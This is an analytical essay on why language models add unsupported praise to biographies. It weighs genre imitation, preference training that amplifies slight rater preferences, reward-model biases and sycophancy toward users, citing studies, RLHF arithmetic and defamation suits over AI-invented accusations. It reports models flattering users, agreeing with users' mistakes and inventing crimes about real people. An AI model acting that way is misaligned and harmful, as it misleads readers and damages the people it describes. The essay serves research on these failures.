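Politicians are a useful test because the people who write about them disagree. A senator's website, press releases and admirers describe the senator differently than opponents do. A model that had learned from the favorable sources might copy their vocabulary as well as their positive tone.

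Koch and Posztos (2026) found something like this in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, where they compared the Wikipedia and Grokipedia biographies of 1,614 American politicians in November 2026. A classifier estimated the probability that each sentence's author supported conservatives and the probability that they supported liberals. A biography's lean was the average difference between the two.

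The researchers compared this lean with a score based on voting records for the 1,022 politicians who had voted in Congress. The score runs from about −1 for the most liberal to 1 for the most conservative. More conservative politicians had more conservative-sounding biographies in both encyclopedias, but the slope was steeper in Grokipedia (0.437) than in Wikipedia (0.210). Koch and Posztos suggest that Grok may write about each politician in the voice of that politician's supporters. For example, Wikipedia reports neutrally that Governor Mike DeWine of Ohio signed an abortion ban, while Grokipedia begins its sentence with "A longstanding pro-life advocate". "Pro-life" is the name that opponents of abortion chose for themselves, though the phrase is not exactly praise.

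Some details fit this suggestion better than others. Phrases typical of Republican speeches in Congress were more common in Grokipedia's biographies of Republicans than in Wikipedia's, as one would expect if Grok had picked up the politicians' own language. There was no such increase in the biographies of Democrats. The difference in lean between the two encyclopedias was also lopsided:

shift to the right = 0.067 + 0.227 × voting score

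A conservative with a score of 0.5 moves 0.18 to the right, but an equally committed liberal, at −0.5, moves only 0.05 to the left. A Democrat at −0.2 moves slightly to the right. If Grok only wrote in the voice of each politician's supporters, the shifts should be about the same size on both sides, so something else seems to be pushing the biographies to the right. Loyalty to Elon Musk, who owns xAI, is not an obvious explanation, because Republicans in races where his political committee had spent heavily shifted about as much as Republicans in similar races where it had not.

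Koch and Posztos also warn that their classifier does not distinguish taking a politician's side from describing the politician's positions. A sentence that accurately reports a vote against abortion may sound conservative even if its author is neutral. This is probably part of why Wikipedia's lean also rises with the voting score. Grokipedia's articles are generally longer, which could give them more room for positions, but Grokipedia's slope was still about twice as steep among the articles closest to Wikipedia's in length. The study measures political lean rather than praise, and covers only one model. Its results make it more plausible that models copy the language of friendly sources, but do not show that they copy praise.

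### When the sources are flattering

Flattering text can be in the model's context as well as its training data, if the model has searched the web or the user has pasted in a press release. *Assisting in Writing Wikipedia-like Articles From Scratch with Large Language Models* (Shao, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes STORM, a system that asks questions about a topic from several points of view, searches the web for answers, drafts an outline, and then has GPT-4 write a long article with citations. It excludes sources that Wikipedia considers unreliable.

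Ten experienced Wikipedia editors reviewed STORM's articles on 20 topics. Seven said the articles sounded "emotional" or "unneutral", which was the most frequent complaint. One counted 17 uses of "significant" in an article about Lahaina, a town in Hawaii. Another objected to a sentence that praised a film festival for "highlighting the power of stories". This editor conceded that the source technically said so, but thought the sentence sounded promotional in Wikipedia's own voice.

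Shao and colleagues blame the web sources, which they say may be biased or promotional. Their sample article on Taylor Hawkins, the Foo Fighters drummer who died in 2022, shows how this could happen. Much of the writing about him by then was tribute. The article calls him "an unforgettable icon", credits him with an "indomitable spirit" and says that he left an "indelible mark" on rock music. It mentions his near-fatal overdose in 2001, but in a passage about his resilience.

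However, copying praise from a source is a different failure from adding praise that the source doesn't support. The article fairly reports an opinion when it quotes Queen's drummer Roger Taylor calling Hawkins a "kind brilliant man". With "unforgettable icon", the model may have copied an admirer's words from the cited source and stated them as its own, or it may have added the praise to a source that merely described a popular drummer. An evaluator would have to read the cited pages to know which had happened. The complaint about Lahaina sounds more like the second case, because the editor called the article's claims of importance vague and unsupported.

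Other developers have expected the same problem. *On the effective transfer of knowledge from English to Hindi Wikipedia* (2024) describes a system that expands Wikipedia articles with material from published biographies. Because biographies may contain subjective language, the system uses a language model to find and rewrite slanted sentences before adding them. This step shows that the designers were worried about subjective language, but not how often praise would have got through without it.

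Models do not always reproduce the tone of their sources. When models summarised Amazon reviews in experiments by Alessa and colleagues, the most common change was from positive to neutral. The genre view is consistent with this, because summaries are usually drier than reviews. But it still lacks a rule for predicting when a model will follow the tone of its source and when it will follow the conventions of the document it is writing.

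### Asking for an encyclopedia entry

If praise comes from genre, a user should be able to remove most of it by asking for a different genre. In the worked example, a request that raises the probability of an encyclopedia entry from 0.5 to 0.9 cuts the praise by about two-thirds. If such a request barely reduced the praise, something other than the choice of genre would have to be producing it.

STORM comes closest to a test of the genre view, since it is designed to write like Wikipedia and editors still found its articles unneutral. But this result is compatible with the genre view. A 3,000-word article has perhaps 150 sentences. At the lower rate of 0.09, about 14 would contain praise, enough for an experienced editor to notice, and at the higher rate about 40 would. Without articles by the same model in another genre, there is no way to know whether the request for an encyclopedic style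 removed most of the praise or none of it. The flattering sources also complicate the result, and most of the topics the editors mention are not people.

Grokipedia is more favourable to many politicians than Wikipedia is, although both are encyclopedias. This also seems to count against the genre view, but xAI's instructions and Grok's later training could have made Grokipedia more favourable.

A proponent of the genre view could reply that a model asked for an encyclopedia entry may not imitate a good one. Promotional pages often borrow the form of an encyclopedia. Wettig and colleagues had to caution in their classifier's instructions that an organisation's "about" page may look like a reference article but contain unverified self-promotion. A model could learn the third-person voice and chronological order from both kinds of page, and the praise from the promotional ones.

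This is a reasonable reply, but it makes the view harder to test, because any praise that remains after the request could be attributed to a hidden promotional genre. To avoid this, a researcher would have to estimate the probability of each genre separately from the praise. They could have a base model continue the same opening a thousand times, ask people to sort the results by genre without regard to warmth, and measure the rate of praise in human-written examples of each genre. The formula would then give a definite prediction that could be wrong.

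A simpler experiment would give an assistant the notes on Ilves and ask for an encyclopedia entry, a staff profile and an obituary, many times each. None of the studies here includes this experiment. If the encyclopedia entries contained much less unsupported praise than the other two genres, that would show that genre matters a great deal. Pretraining might not be the only cause, though, because later training could also have taught the assistant what each genre should sound like.

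## The view that preference training rewards praise

A person choosing between two biographies of a stranger may prefer the kinder one. Suppose a rater, a worker who compares answers for a developer, sees two drafts about Marta Ilves, a bridge engineer. Both list her jobs and bridges, but one also calls her a visionary. The rater has perhaps a minute and no reason to doubt the compliment, and the warmer draft reads more like a finished biography. If raters choose drafts like this even slightly more often, preference training can teach the model to praise people habitually.

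Raters can reward flattery without wanting it, because their preference for it can be too slight for them to notice. This view also explains why an assistant might keep praising people in encyclopedia entries, which the genre view explains poorly. Its training could have rewarded warmth in every genre.

### From a slight preference to a habit

Developers often turn raters' choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952. It gives every answer a reward, *r*, and assumes that the chance of a rater choosing answer A over answer B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

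P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Two answers with equal rewards each win half the time, and an answer whose reward is higher by 1 wins 73% of the time. If raters choose the warmer biography 52.4% of the time, the formula implies that its reward is higher by ln(0.524 / 0.476), or about 0.096.

Reinforcement learning then adjusts the assistant to earn higher rewards. Without a brake, this could produce bizarre text that happens to score well, so developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model's probabilities. The weight of the penalty is a number, β. At the best possible balance, moving a little probability from one answer to another brings no gain, which means that this quantity is the same for every answer:

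r − β × ln(new probability / original probability)

Rearranging it gives the standard result:

new probability ∝ original probability × e^(r/β)

A smaller β means a weaker penalty and therefore stronger optimisation. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use the same result but define β the other way up, so that a larger value means stronger optimisation. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.)

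Suppose 30% of an assistant's biographies contained praise before this training, or odds of 0.43 to 1. With a reward edge of 0.096 and β at 0.1, training multiplies those odds by e^0.96, or 2.6, so about 53% of biographies then contain praise. With β at 0.05, training multiplies the original odds by 6.8, and the share rises to about 75%. The table repeats the calculation for other preferences.

| Raters choose the warmer draft | Reward edge | Share with praise, β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
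|---|---|---|---|---|
| 47.6% | −0.096 | 28% | 14% | 6% |
| 50% | 0 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 52.4% | 0.096 | 32% | 53% | 75% |
| 55% | 0.201 | 34% | 76% | 96% |

The top row shows that, by the same argument, strong optimisation would nearly eliminate praise if raters disliked it as slightly as the view supposes they like it.

The 30% and the values of β are invented, and the calculation is idealised. It assumes that the reward model has learned the edge exactly, that training reaches the best balance, and that drafts with and without praise are otherwise equally good. This kind of training also only multiplies the probability of what the original model already writes. If one biography in 1,000 contained praise before training, fewer than one in 100 would afterwards, even at a β of 0.05. The preference view therefore depends on the genre view, or something like it, to explain where the praise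 that training amplifies comes from.

### Where the 52.4% comes from

The 52.4% figure measures word choice in scientific abstracts, not praise of people. *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025) examines why models overuse words such as "delve" and "intricate".

Juzek and Ward began by comparing two versions of Meta's small model Llama 3.2-3B: the base model and the Instruct version, which has also had preference training. Each version continued the first halves of 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020, before chatbots were widely available. Instruct used "nuanced" more than 80 times as often as the base model did, and "underscore" about 29 times as often. It used 814 words significantly more than the base model, and all but one of these were also more common in its text than in the human-written second halves. Juzek and Ward consider preference training the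 most plausible cause, although Meta also taught Instruct to follow instructions and gave it safety training.

They then tested whether people like these words. Llama Instruct wrote 500 versions of each of 50 abstracts from a list of keywords. The researchers kept versions of 90 to 110 words that contained no notorious AI words such as "realm". They scored these by how many of Instruct's favoured words each contained, giving more weight to words whose use had risen more. For 30 of the abstracts, they paired a high-scoring version with a low-scoring one.

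Juzek and Ward recruited 400 people from countries in the Global South where English is widely used, because technology companies often hire raters there. They asked each person to choose one version from each of 20 pairs. Many failed the attention checks or answered too quickly, and excluding them left 4,039 of a possible 8,000 ratings. Raters chose the version with more of the favoured words in 52.4% of the remaining ratings.

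The 52.4% preference for praise is less certain than it looks. It is statistically significant in a simple test, but that test treats all 4,039 ratings as independent, even though each pair received about 135 ratings and one person could give 20. The researchers' regression allows for differences between pairs and between people, and it also gives 52.4%. However, its reported significance comes from comparing that figure with 0%, when indifferent raters would average 50%. The regression implies a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 49% to 55%. In the example with a β of 0.05, that range means the share of biographies with praise after training could be anywhere from 20% to 97%.

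The word "nuanced" also fits the theory poorly. Its use had risen the most of any word, but raters chose the high-scoring version only 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced", compared with 54.5% in the other pairs. Juzek and Ward suggest that the word stood out and put people off, as "delve" now does. If so, a conspicuous compliment like "visionary" might make raters less likely to choose a biography, while a less noticeable one like "dedicated" might not.

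They also suggest that raters who skim unfamiliar text treat certain words as a sign of quality. This could easily happen with biographies, because a rater who has never heard of Ilves may take a confident compliment as a sign that the writer knows the subject.

### What reward models score highly

A reward model can distort raters' preferences before reinforcement learning begins. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) looked for such distortions in five features of answers: length, list-like structure, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement with the user.

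An answer with more jargon probably differs from a plainer one in other ways too, so it is hard to isolate the effect of one feature. The researchers used a method from *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024), in which a language model rewrites each answer to add the feature, then rewrites that text to remove it. They compared the two rewrites and ignored the original, because rewriting has side effects. GPT-4o, for example, tends to correct typing errors even when told to change nothing else, so an original with typos would score lower than its rewrite for reasons unrelated to the feature. Both rewrites have had their errors corrected, so this side effect cancels out.

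Bharadwaj and colleagues made 100 such pairs for each feature and collected three human judgements on each pair. Four public reward models scored the longer answer higher in 60.1% of pairs, while people preferred it in 33.7%. For jargon, the figures were 47.5% for the reward models and 20.9% for people. Across all five features, the reward models' scores differed from the human majority's preference 39.4% of the time.

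Vagueness is the feature most like unsupported praise. The vague answers made many broad claims instead of a few specific ones. The reward models scored them higher in about 61% of pairs and disagreed with the human judges more than half the time. The researchers suggest that raters penalise vague statements less because they are harder to prove false. "Lasting legacy", for example, is harder to disprove than "14 bridges". However, the answers were to questions about language-technology research, and the researchers themselves were the human judges.

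The results for sycophancy support the preference view less strongly. The reward models chose the more agreeable answer about as often as people did, which was about 50% of the time. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, acting as judges, chose it in roughly 75% to 85% of cases. AI judges could therefore introduce a preference for flattery into training even if human raters did not have one.

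Some of the distortion may begin as a slight imbalance in the training data. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons from the data behind these reward models, raters chose the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one answer contained any. Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to correct such imbalances by adding new comparisons. They took pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, had GPT-4o add it to the answer raters had rejected, and trained the reward models further on the result. The models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and for vagueness it fell by almost 23 percentage points. For sycophancy it rose from 40.6% to 44.4%, though this could be chance. The researchers think they overcorrected, since the reward models had already chosen sycophantic answers slightly less often than people. A developer could apply the same method to praise by adding "visionary"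 to rejected biographies, but would first need to know whether the reward model overvalues praise.

Some evidence suggests that positive language earns higher rewards. Reber and colleagues applied their method to sentiment and found a larger effect than a simple comparison of positive and negative answers would suggest. In one of their samples, an answer that described bouillabaisse as a wonderful seafood soup scored 0.102, and a version that described it as disappointing scored 0.051. This compares praise with criticism, so a neutral description might have scored as well as the praise. Changing the sentiment can also change the facts. One negative rewrite turned a list of what a criminal justice degree can do into a list of what it cannot, and scored 0.039 against 0.109 for the positive version. The positive version may have scored higher simply because it was more accurate.

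*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) reports how ten reward models scored every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" One model's highest-scoring tokens included "LOVE", "wonder" and "HOPE". The scores distinguished more finely between positive words than between negative ones, but a negative question reversed this. Reward models may therefore score words highly because they suit the question, rather than because they are positive. The models also differed considerably, even when their training was similar, so a finding about one may not apply to another.

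Users' votes show a much stronger preference than 52.4%. Arena, which runs a leaderboard where people vote between two chatbots' answers, reported in 2025 that answers with a very positive tone beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. This comparison does not rule out that cheerful answers are also better in other ways. Arena also had Gemini label the chatbot's tone and ignore how positive the content was, so a calm biography that called Ilves a visionary could count as neutral.

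### Reward tilt

The worked example assumed that warm and plain drafts differ only in their praise. Shapira and colleagues drop this assumption in their analysis of agreement with users' mistakes. For each prompt, they calculate the reward tilt, which is the average reward of answers that endorse the user's false belief minus the average reward of answers that correct it. For biographies, the tilt would be the average reward of drafts with praise minus that of drafts without.

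Weak optimisation provably makes a behaviour more common when drafts that show it earn a higher average reward than drafts that don't. Strong optimisation depends more on the very highest rewards, because training weights each draft by e^(r/β), which grows quickly with the reward r when β is small. Praise could then spread even if warm drafts scored worse on average than plain ones, as long as the highest-scoring drafts tended to be warm.

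The tilt can be negative even when raters prefer praise in most comparisons. When the Bradley–Terry model fits the data, the tilt equals the average log-odds of the warm draft winning, and a few pairs in which the warm draft almost always loses can lower that average sharply. Suppose that in nine pairs out of ten, raters choose the warm draft 60% of the time, and that in the tenth the praise is so absurd that they choose the warm draft only 2% of the time. Warm drafts win 54% of comparisons overall, but the average log-odds is 0.9 × 0.405 − 0.1 × 3.89, or about −0.02, so weak optimisation would make praise slightly rarer.

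To measure the tilt in practice, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added a user's mistaken suggestion or a challenge to a correct answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on 30% to 40% of prompts. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of answers increased, the selected answer agreed with the user more often on prompts with a positive tilt and less often on the rest. This is good evidence that reward tilt predicts which way optimisation pushes a model.

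It is hard to say whether biographies would show more tilt or less. When a user is wrong about a fact, a reward for accuracy works against the reward for agreement. Calling Ilves a visionary contradicts nothing in her notes, so a reward for accuracy may not discourage it. But Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters favour agreement because it seems supportive and spares the user embarrassment, or because they share the user's mistake. These motives give raters no reason to favour praise of an engineer they have never heard of.

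They also conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt rates the answers. This seems likely for biographies, because a woman who asked for a biography of her mother would presumably value a compliment more than a hired rater would.

### What raters' choices show

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined raters' choices directly in three public datasets and found no uniform preference for flattery. In HH-RLHF, hired workers play the part of users. Chatbot Arena contains votes from real users, and Community Alignment contains choices by people in five countries, collected to study differences in values. A language model graded how far each answer went along with the user's claim, from a strong challenge to explicit endorsement.

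| Dataset | Chosen answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5% |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues call these gaps weak and argue that they undermine the simple account that human feedback teaches models to flatter. But the small gaps are not very reassuring, because most comparisons in two of the datasets are ties. When the answers did differ, the more agreeable one won about 59% of the time in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52.5% of the time in Community Alignment. Even the lowest of these rates matches the 52.4% that was enough to raise the share of biographies containing praise from 30% to 75% in the worked example. However, the chosen answers may also have been better in other ways, so these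 rates do not isolate a preference for agreement.

The variation within the datasets is a better objection. Raters in all three datasets favoured agreement when the user had made a valid factual claim, as they should. For invalid claims about morality or relationships, the gap in favour of agreement was +23.4% in Chatbot Arena, +3.4% in HH-RLHF and −2.3% in Community Alignment. Higher stakes widened the overall gap in Chatbot Arena from 7.8% to 16.3%, but narrowed it in HH-RLHF from 12.5% to 2.9%. Raters' preferences seem to depend on the claim, the subject and the instructions. Someone voting for a favourite chatbot may judge differently from someone taking part in a study of values.

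Raters of biographies could be equally discerning. They might like "award-winning" when the notes mention a prize and dislike "visionary" when nothing supports it. Preference training could still go wrong, because a reward model may learn a cruder rule than the raters followed. Bhattacharjee and colleagues warn that if the data is full of valid claims, a reward model could learn to reward agreement in general. It could likewise learn to reward praise in general if the data is full of deserved compliments.

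Their second experiment replaced human raters with an AI judge. They had Claude write grading rubrics for 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. Some of the rubrics still rewarded it; the one for social harmony favoured answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers trained Llama 3.2 3B with each rubric, and separately with a rubric for the opposite value. After 1,000 training steps, the models trained on the values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for those trained on the opposites. The difference had grown steadily from 0.3 percentage points at step 10. A rubric for warmth or respect in biographies might encourage praise in the same way.

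A gap of three points is far smaller than the jumps in the worked example, even though the researchers picked values likely to produce an effect. Of twenty values chosen at random, some raised agreement and others lowered it. One short training run on a small model doesn't show what a leading developer's full training would do, but it is a reason to treat the formula's predictions as an upper limit that real training may not come close to.

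Placing a short profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models. This was the largest effect in the study, and it involved no training.

### Adding one sentence of praise

These studies concern agreement with the user, style, or general positivity. Research on praise has also looked at praise of the user. Vennemeyer and colleagues found excessive praise in 12% of responses from Claude Sonnet 4.6, 15% from GPT-5.4 and 32% from DeepSeek V4 Flash. It was concentrated in topics without a clear right answer. Claude's rate was 0.3% for chemistry questions and 41.9% for moral reasoning. Judging a person's life's work has no clear right answer either, so models might overpraise the subjects of biographies for the same reason.

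A more direct experiment would be cheap. A researcher could take a plain, accurate biography of Ilves, add "She was a visionary in her field", and measure how much the reward changed. The rest of the text would stay the same, so there would be no side effects of rewriting to correct. The extra sentence would make the biography longer, which some reward models favour, so the comparison should be with a neutral sentence of the same length, such as "She was an employee of the county":

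reward for praise = r(biography + compliment) − r(biography + neutral sentence)

The prompt should include Ilves's notes, and some versions should add a compliment that the notes support. If "visionary" and "award-winning" raised the score equally, the reward model would be rewarding praise without regard to evidence. The test would need many subjects, compliments and reward models, because reward models differ so much. It would also need people to judge the same pairs, partly because reward models use different scales, so a difference of 0.1 may be trivial on one and large on another.

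Nobody seems to have published such a test. The sentiment experiment by Reber and colleagues comes closest, but it changes the tone of whole answers, few of which are about a person. Comparing the sentiment of models' answers before and after training would show any change in tone, but not whether a reward for praise caused it.

The human judgements would help to identify the cause. If people were indifferent to the added compliment but reward models scored it higher, the problem would be how reward models generalise, and new training comparisons might fix it. If people liked the compliment too, the reward models would be reflecting their taste accurately. If neither people nor reward models favoured it, the preference view would be doubtful, unless the bias came from AI judges.

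Even a clear result would apply only to the reward models tested. Christian and colleagues noted in 2025 that no major laboratory had openly released a reward model, so outsiders would have to rely on public substitutes. A higher reward for praise also doesn't show how much an assistant's writing would change. Following the method of Shapira and colleagues, a researcher could estimate this by having a model write many biographies of Ilves, keeping the one with the highest reward, and checking whether the selected biography contains more praise as the number of drafts increases.

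## The view that praise is the safe or welcome answer

A reward for warmth would favour compliments regardless of who the subject was or who had asked. Two other explanations for flattery depend on the people involved. One is that praise is safer, because a false insult about a real person can cause a developer far more trouble than a false compliment. The other is sycophancy by proxy, in which an assistant praises the subject to please a user who may be the subject's relative, employee or admirer.

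### Unequal costs

If an assistant falsely writes that Marta Ilves took a bribe from a contractor, her family and former employer will complain, and Ilves could have sued if she were alive, but probably nobody will complain if it falsely calls her a visionary. A developer that learns from complaints and legal advice will therefore correct damaging mistakes much more often than flattering ones. Without knowing any law, the assistant can learn from those corrections that flattering errors are tolerable.

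Caution alone should produce dull biographies rather than flattering ones, because neutral sentences are safer than compliments. The expected harm of a sentence is the chance that it is false multiplied by the harm it does if it is. Suppose that an insult and a compliment each have a 10% chance of being false, and that a false insult does 1,000 units of harm and a false compliment 1. On these invented numbers, the expected harm is 100 for the insult and 0.1 for the compliment, but zero for a neutral sentence such as "She worked for the county."

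The explanation also requires some pressure to give a verdict, and that pressure plausibly exists. Readers expect a biography to say why its subject matters, and a user may ask outright whether Ilves was a good engineer. If the assistant has to give a verdict and has learned to avoid unkind ones, it can only give a kind one.

Even so, a cautious assistant would mostly remove criticism. If a ten-sentence draft has three compliments, one criticism and six neutral sentences, deleting the criticism raises the share of praise from 30% to 33%, and replacing it with a compliment raises it to 40%. A cautious assistant would drop a negative fact such as the closure of Ilves's bridge, which would make the account more favorable without adding unsupported praise.

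### What people sue over

The legal risk is real, though no developer seems to have lost much money to it yet. In Georgia, the radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI because ChatGPT had told a journalist, Riehl, that Walters had been accused of embezzling from a gun-rights foundation. The court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 for three separate reasons, as Eric Goldman's blog recounts in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*. Riehl had seen OpenAI's warnings and did not believe ChatGPT's answer, so the answer had not conveyed "actual facts" to him. Walters had not shown that OpenAI was careless or had acted with actual malice, which means knowing that a statement is false or recklessly ignoring whether it is. He had also conceded that he suffered no damage.

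Later plaintiffs have got further. Robby Starbuck, an American activist, sued Google over 22 statements that he says its AI tools made between August and October 2025, including false accusations of sexual assault and a fictitious criminal record. In July 2026, Judge Adams in Delaware refused to dismiss the case (*Starbuck v. Google LLC*, 2026). Google had relied on *Walters*, but Adams pointed out that the Georgia court ruled after the parties had gathered evidence. At this earlier stage, a Delaware plaintiff only needs a claim that could conceivably succeed. Starbuck also says he warned Google's legal department before any of the 22 statements appeared. The ruling does not decide whether his allegations are true. According to *Google is fighting the defamation battle Meta caved on*, Starbuck is asking for $15 million. Meta settled a similar suit from him in August 2025 and hired him as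 an adviser on political bias. As of late 2025, no US court had awarded damages for defamation by a chatbot.

A business may have a stronger claim because it can show lost sales. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, says Google's AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries above search results, falsely reported that the state's attorney general was suing it. One customer allegedly cancelled a $150,000 contract. The company first put its 2024 losses at $24.7 million and later estimated its total damages at $110 million to $210 million. In January 2026 a federal judge sent the case back to state court because Google had missed the deadline to move it to federal court, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026).

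James Keene's suit in Illinois is also continuing. Keene, who describes himself as a former FBI operative, says AI Overviews stated that he was serving a life sentence for murdering three women. A judge let part of the case proceed in September 2026, and Keene filed an amended complaint in October, according to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026).

Warnings may protect developers less in Europe. On 28 May 2026, a Munich court held Google directly liable for false claims in its AI Overviews. PPC Land's *A German judge just made Google responsible for what its AI says* reports that each breach of the injunction could bring a fine of up to €250,000. Google had argued that users know not to trust AI blindly and can check the links. Connor reported for the broadcaster Deutsche Welle that the judges rejected this argument because the overview made sense on its own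 and gave readers no sign that it was unreliable. Google said it would appeal.

These cases support the claim that false insults are expensive, but they are weaker evidence that this expense leads models to flatter people.

The defamation claims all concern false statements of fact, such as a conviction or a lawsuit. "Mediocre engineer" is an opinion, and opinions rarely lead to liability unless they imply facts. Developers therefore have good legal reason to prevent invented crimes but much less to prefer "visionary" to "mediocre". They also have no legal reason to hide the fault in Ilves's bridge, since the notes document it and truth is a defence. Ilves is also dead, and US law generally doesn't let anyone sue for defamation of the dead, so a model that praises her out of legal caution must be applying a habit it learned for living people.

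If the plaintiffs in these suits are right, the caution is patchy, because several widely used systems made grave and baseless accusations against named people. Starbuck alleges that Google's Bard, when asked, argued for his execution. Such failures could still be rare exceptions in systems that usually describe people favorably, and lawsuits can't show how often they occur.

The risk of offending real people cannot be the whole reason models flatter their subjects, because some of the most positive text in the evidence so far describes invented people, who could never sue. Li, Chen and colleagues found that models' descriptions of invented Americans became more positive the more freely the models wrote. Wikipedia's editors found the same inflated language in articles about a statistical institute and an aircraft engine.

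### What developers tell their models

Developers' written rules include reasons for caution, but also rules against flattery. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) lists three general principles for how its models should behave: give users as much help and freedom as is safe and feasible, minimise harm, and follow sensible defaults. The harm principle could lead a model to hold back criticism of a named person, but the freedom principle suggests that it should write a critical profile when a user wants one.

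The more specific rules are mostly against flattery. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists the headings of the February 2025 version. They prohibit abuse and hateful content about protected groups, but they also prohibit lying and sycophancy and call for an objective point of view. The sycophancy rule is a default that users can override, so a model can write a glowing tribute for a daughter who asks for one without breaking the rule. But sycophancy is about how a model treats the user, so a model could follow the rule and still overpraise Ilves to a stranger.

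Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) sets out the character the company wants its general-access models to have. In Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026), Anthropic's Amanda Askell explains how the constitution deals with flattery. Claude may say things that are hard to hear, provided it isn't harsh, because doing so can be a way of caring for the person. That reasoning is also about the user. Omitting the closure from Ilves's biography does not spare her feelings, and telling her about it would not help her. The case for candour in the biography depends on what its readers need to know.

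A written rule is not good evidence of how a model behaves. *SpecEval* (2025) points out that OpenAI's rules already prohibited sycophancy when an April 2025 update made GPT-4o excessively sycophantic. Any effect of caution has to be measured in the models' answers.

One way to measure it would be to ask for two paragraphs about the same named person, one making the case that they did good work and the other that they did bad work:

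reluctance gap = share of critical requests refused or softened − share of favourable requests refused or softened

The notes would need to support both paragraphs equally well, because otherwise a model might refuse to criticise only for lack of evidence. In Ilves's case, the prize would support one paragraph and the bridge closure the other. A large gap would show that models are more willing to praise than to criticise, but not that they praise people without being asked. To test that, the researcher would also need biographies written from the same notes with no instruction about tone.

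### Pleasing the person who asks

Few people have reason to ask about a retired county engineer like Ilves. Those who do are likely to be her children, her old colleagues, someone at the roads department writing a tribute, or Ilves herself while she was alive. Most of them would welcome a compliment to her. An assistant that had learned this could please its users by praising Ilves, even if they never mentioned a connection to her.

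The assistant can be unsure who is asking and still do best by praising. Let *q* be the probability that the user has a friendly tie to the subject, *g* what the assistant gains by pleasing such a user, and *c* what it loses by irritating anyone else. Praise pays on average when:

q × g > (1 − q) × c, or equivalently q > c / (g + c)

If pleasing a relative matters three times as much as irritating a stranger, praise is the better choice once *q* exceeds 25%. A *q* that high is plausible for Ilves but implausible for a president, whom millions of strangers ask about. Sycophancy by proxy therefore implies more flattery of obscure people. The genre view implies the same, because web pages about obscure people are mostly friendly, so finding that pattern would not show which view is right.

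People also look someone up before hiring them, renting them a flat or writing an exposé. Praise would serve these users poorly, and the more common they are, the lower *q* is. Some examples from the lawsuits also fit the proxy view poorly. Riehl sat on the board of the foundation that Walters represented in the media, though ChatGPT presumably had no information about this connection. Adams left open whether Starbuck had personally received some of the 22 statements. If he had, the system generated accusations of terrible crimes in response to his questions about himself.

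The best evidence for the proxy view comes from the test by Sharma and colleagues, in which assistants changed their feedback on a text when users said they liked it or had written it. The researchers had GPT-4 judge which feedback was warmer with a hint than without one. They called the share of texts with warmer feedback "feedback positivity", and calculated:

feedback sycophancy = average positivity with a favourable hint − average positivity with an unfavourable hint

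A positivity of 85% means that 85 texts in 100 received warmer feedback than before, whether slightly or much warmer. Positivity therefore measures how often the hint worked, not how much praise it added.

A biography version would replace the texts with notes about people, and the hints with "she was my mother" and "I have no connection with her". The second hint would test whether the assistant already assumes that a user with no stated tie is probably a relative. If it does, denying the tie should make the biography less warm than the version with no hint. If the denial changes nothing, the praise in an ordinary biography probably isn't there to please a suspected relative, even if "she was my mother" makes the biography warmer.

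Users can also signal what they want without stating an opinion. In another experiment, Sharma and colleagues asked assistants to analyse famous poems but named the wrong poet. The assistants often repeated the mistake, although they could name the right poet when asked. A user who requests a biography of "the visionary engineer Marta Ilves" may likewise get one that calls her visionary. The researchers also analysed 15,000 of the human choices used to train assistants. Whether an answer matched the user's beliefs and preferences, including ones the user only implied, was among the best predictors of whether people chose it, though they also tended to prefer truthful answers.

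The assistants in these experiments date from 2023 or earlier, but Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that newer models still respond to information about a user in a short profile. Integrity Institute's *Claude’s AI Constitution Series* quotes a 2026 study in *Science* in which people judged sycophantic answers more trustworthy and said they were more likely to return for similar questions. But those people were asking about their own quarrels, and someone who wants facts about a stranger may not value flattery of that stranger in the same way.

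### Is praise of others the same behaviour inside the model?

Most of this evidence concerns agreement, and agreement and praise appear to be separate behaviours. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* examined the numbers that pass through a model's successive layers as it processes text. The researchers took simple arithmetic problems and factual questions on which the model knew the right answer. They varied whether the user's claim was right, whether the response agreed with it, and whether the response also contained a compliment such as "You are fantastic". For each behaviour they then calculated a direction, *w*:

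w = average activity when the behaviour is present − average activity when it is absent

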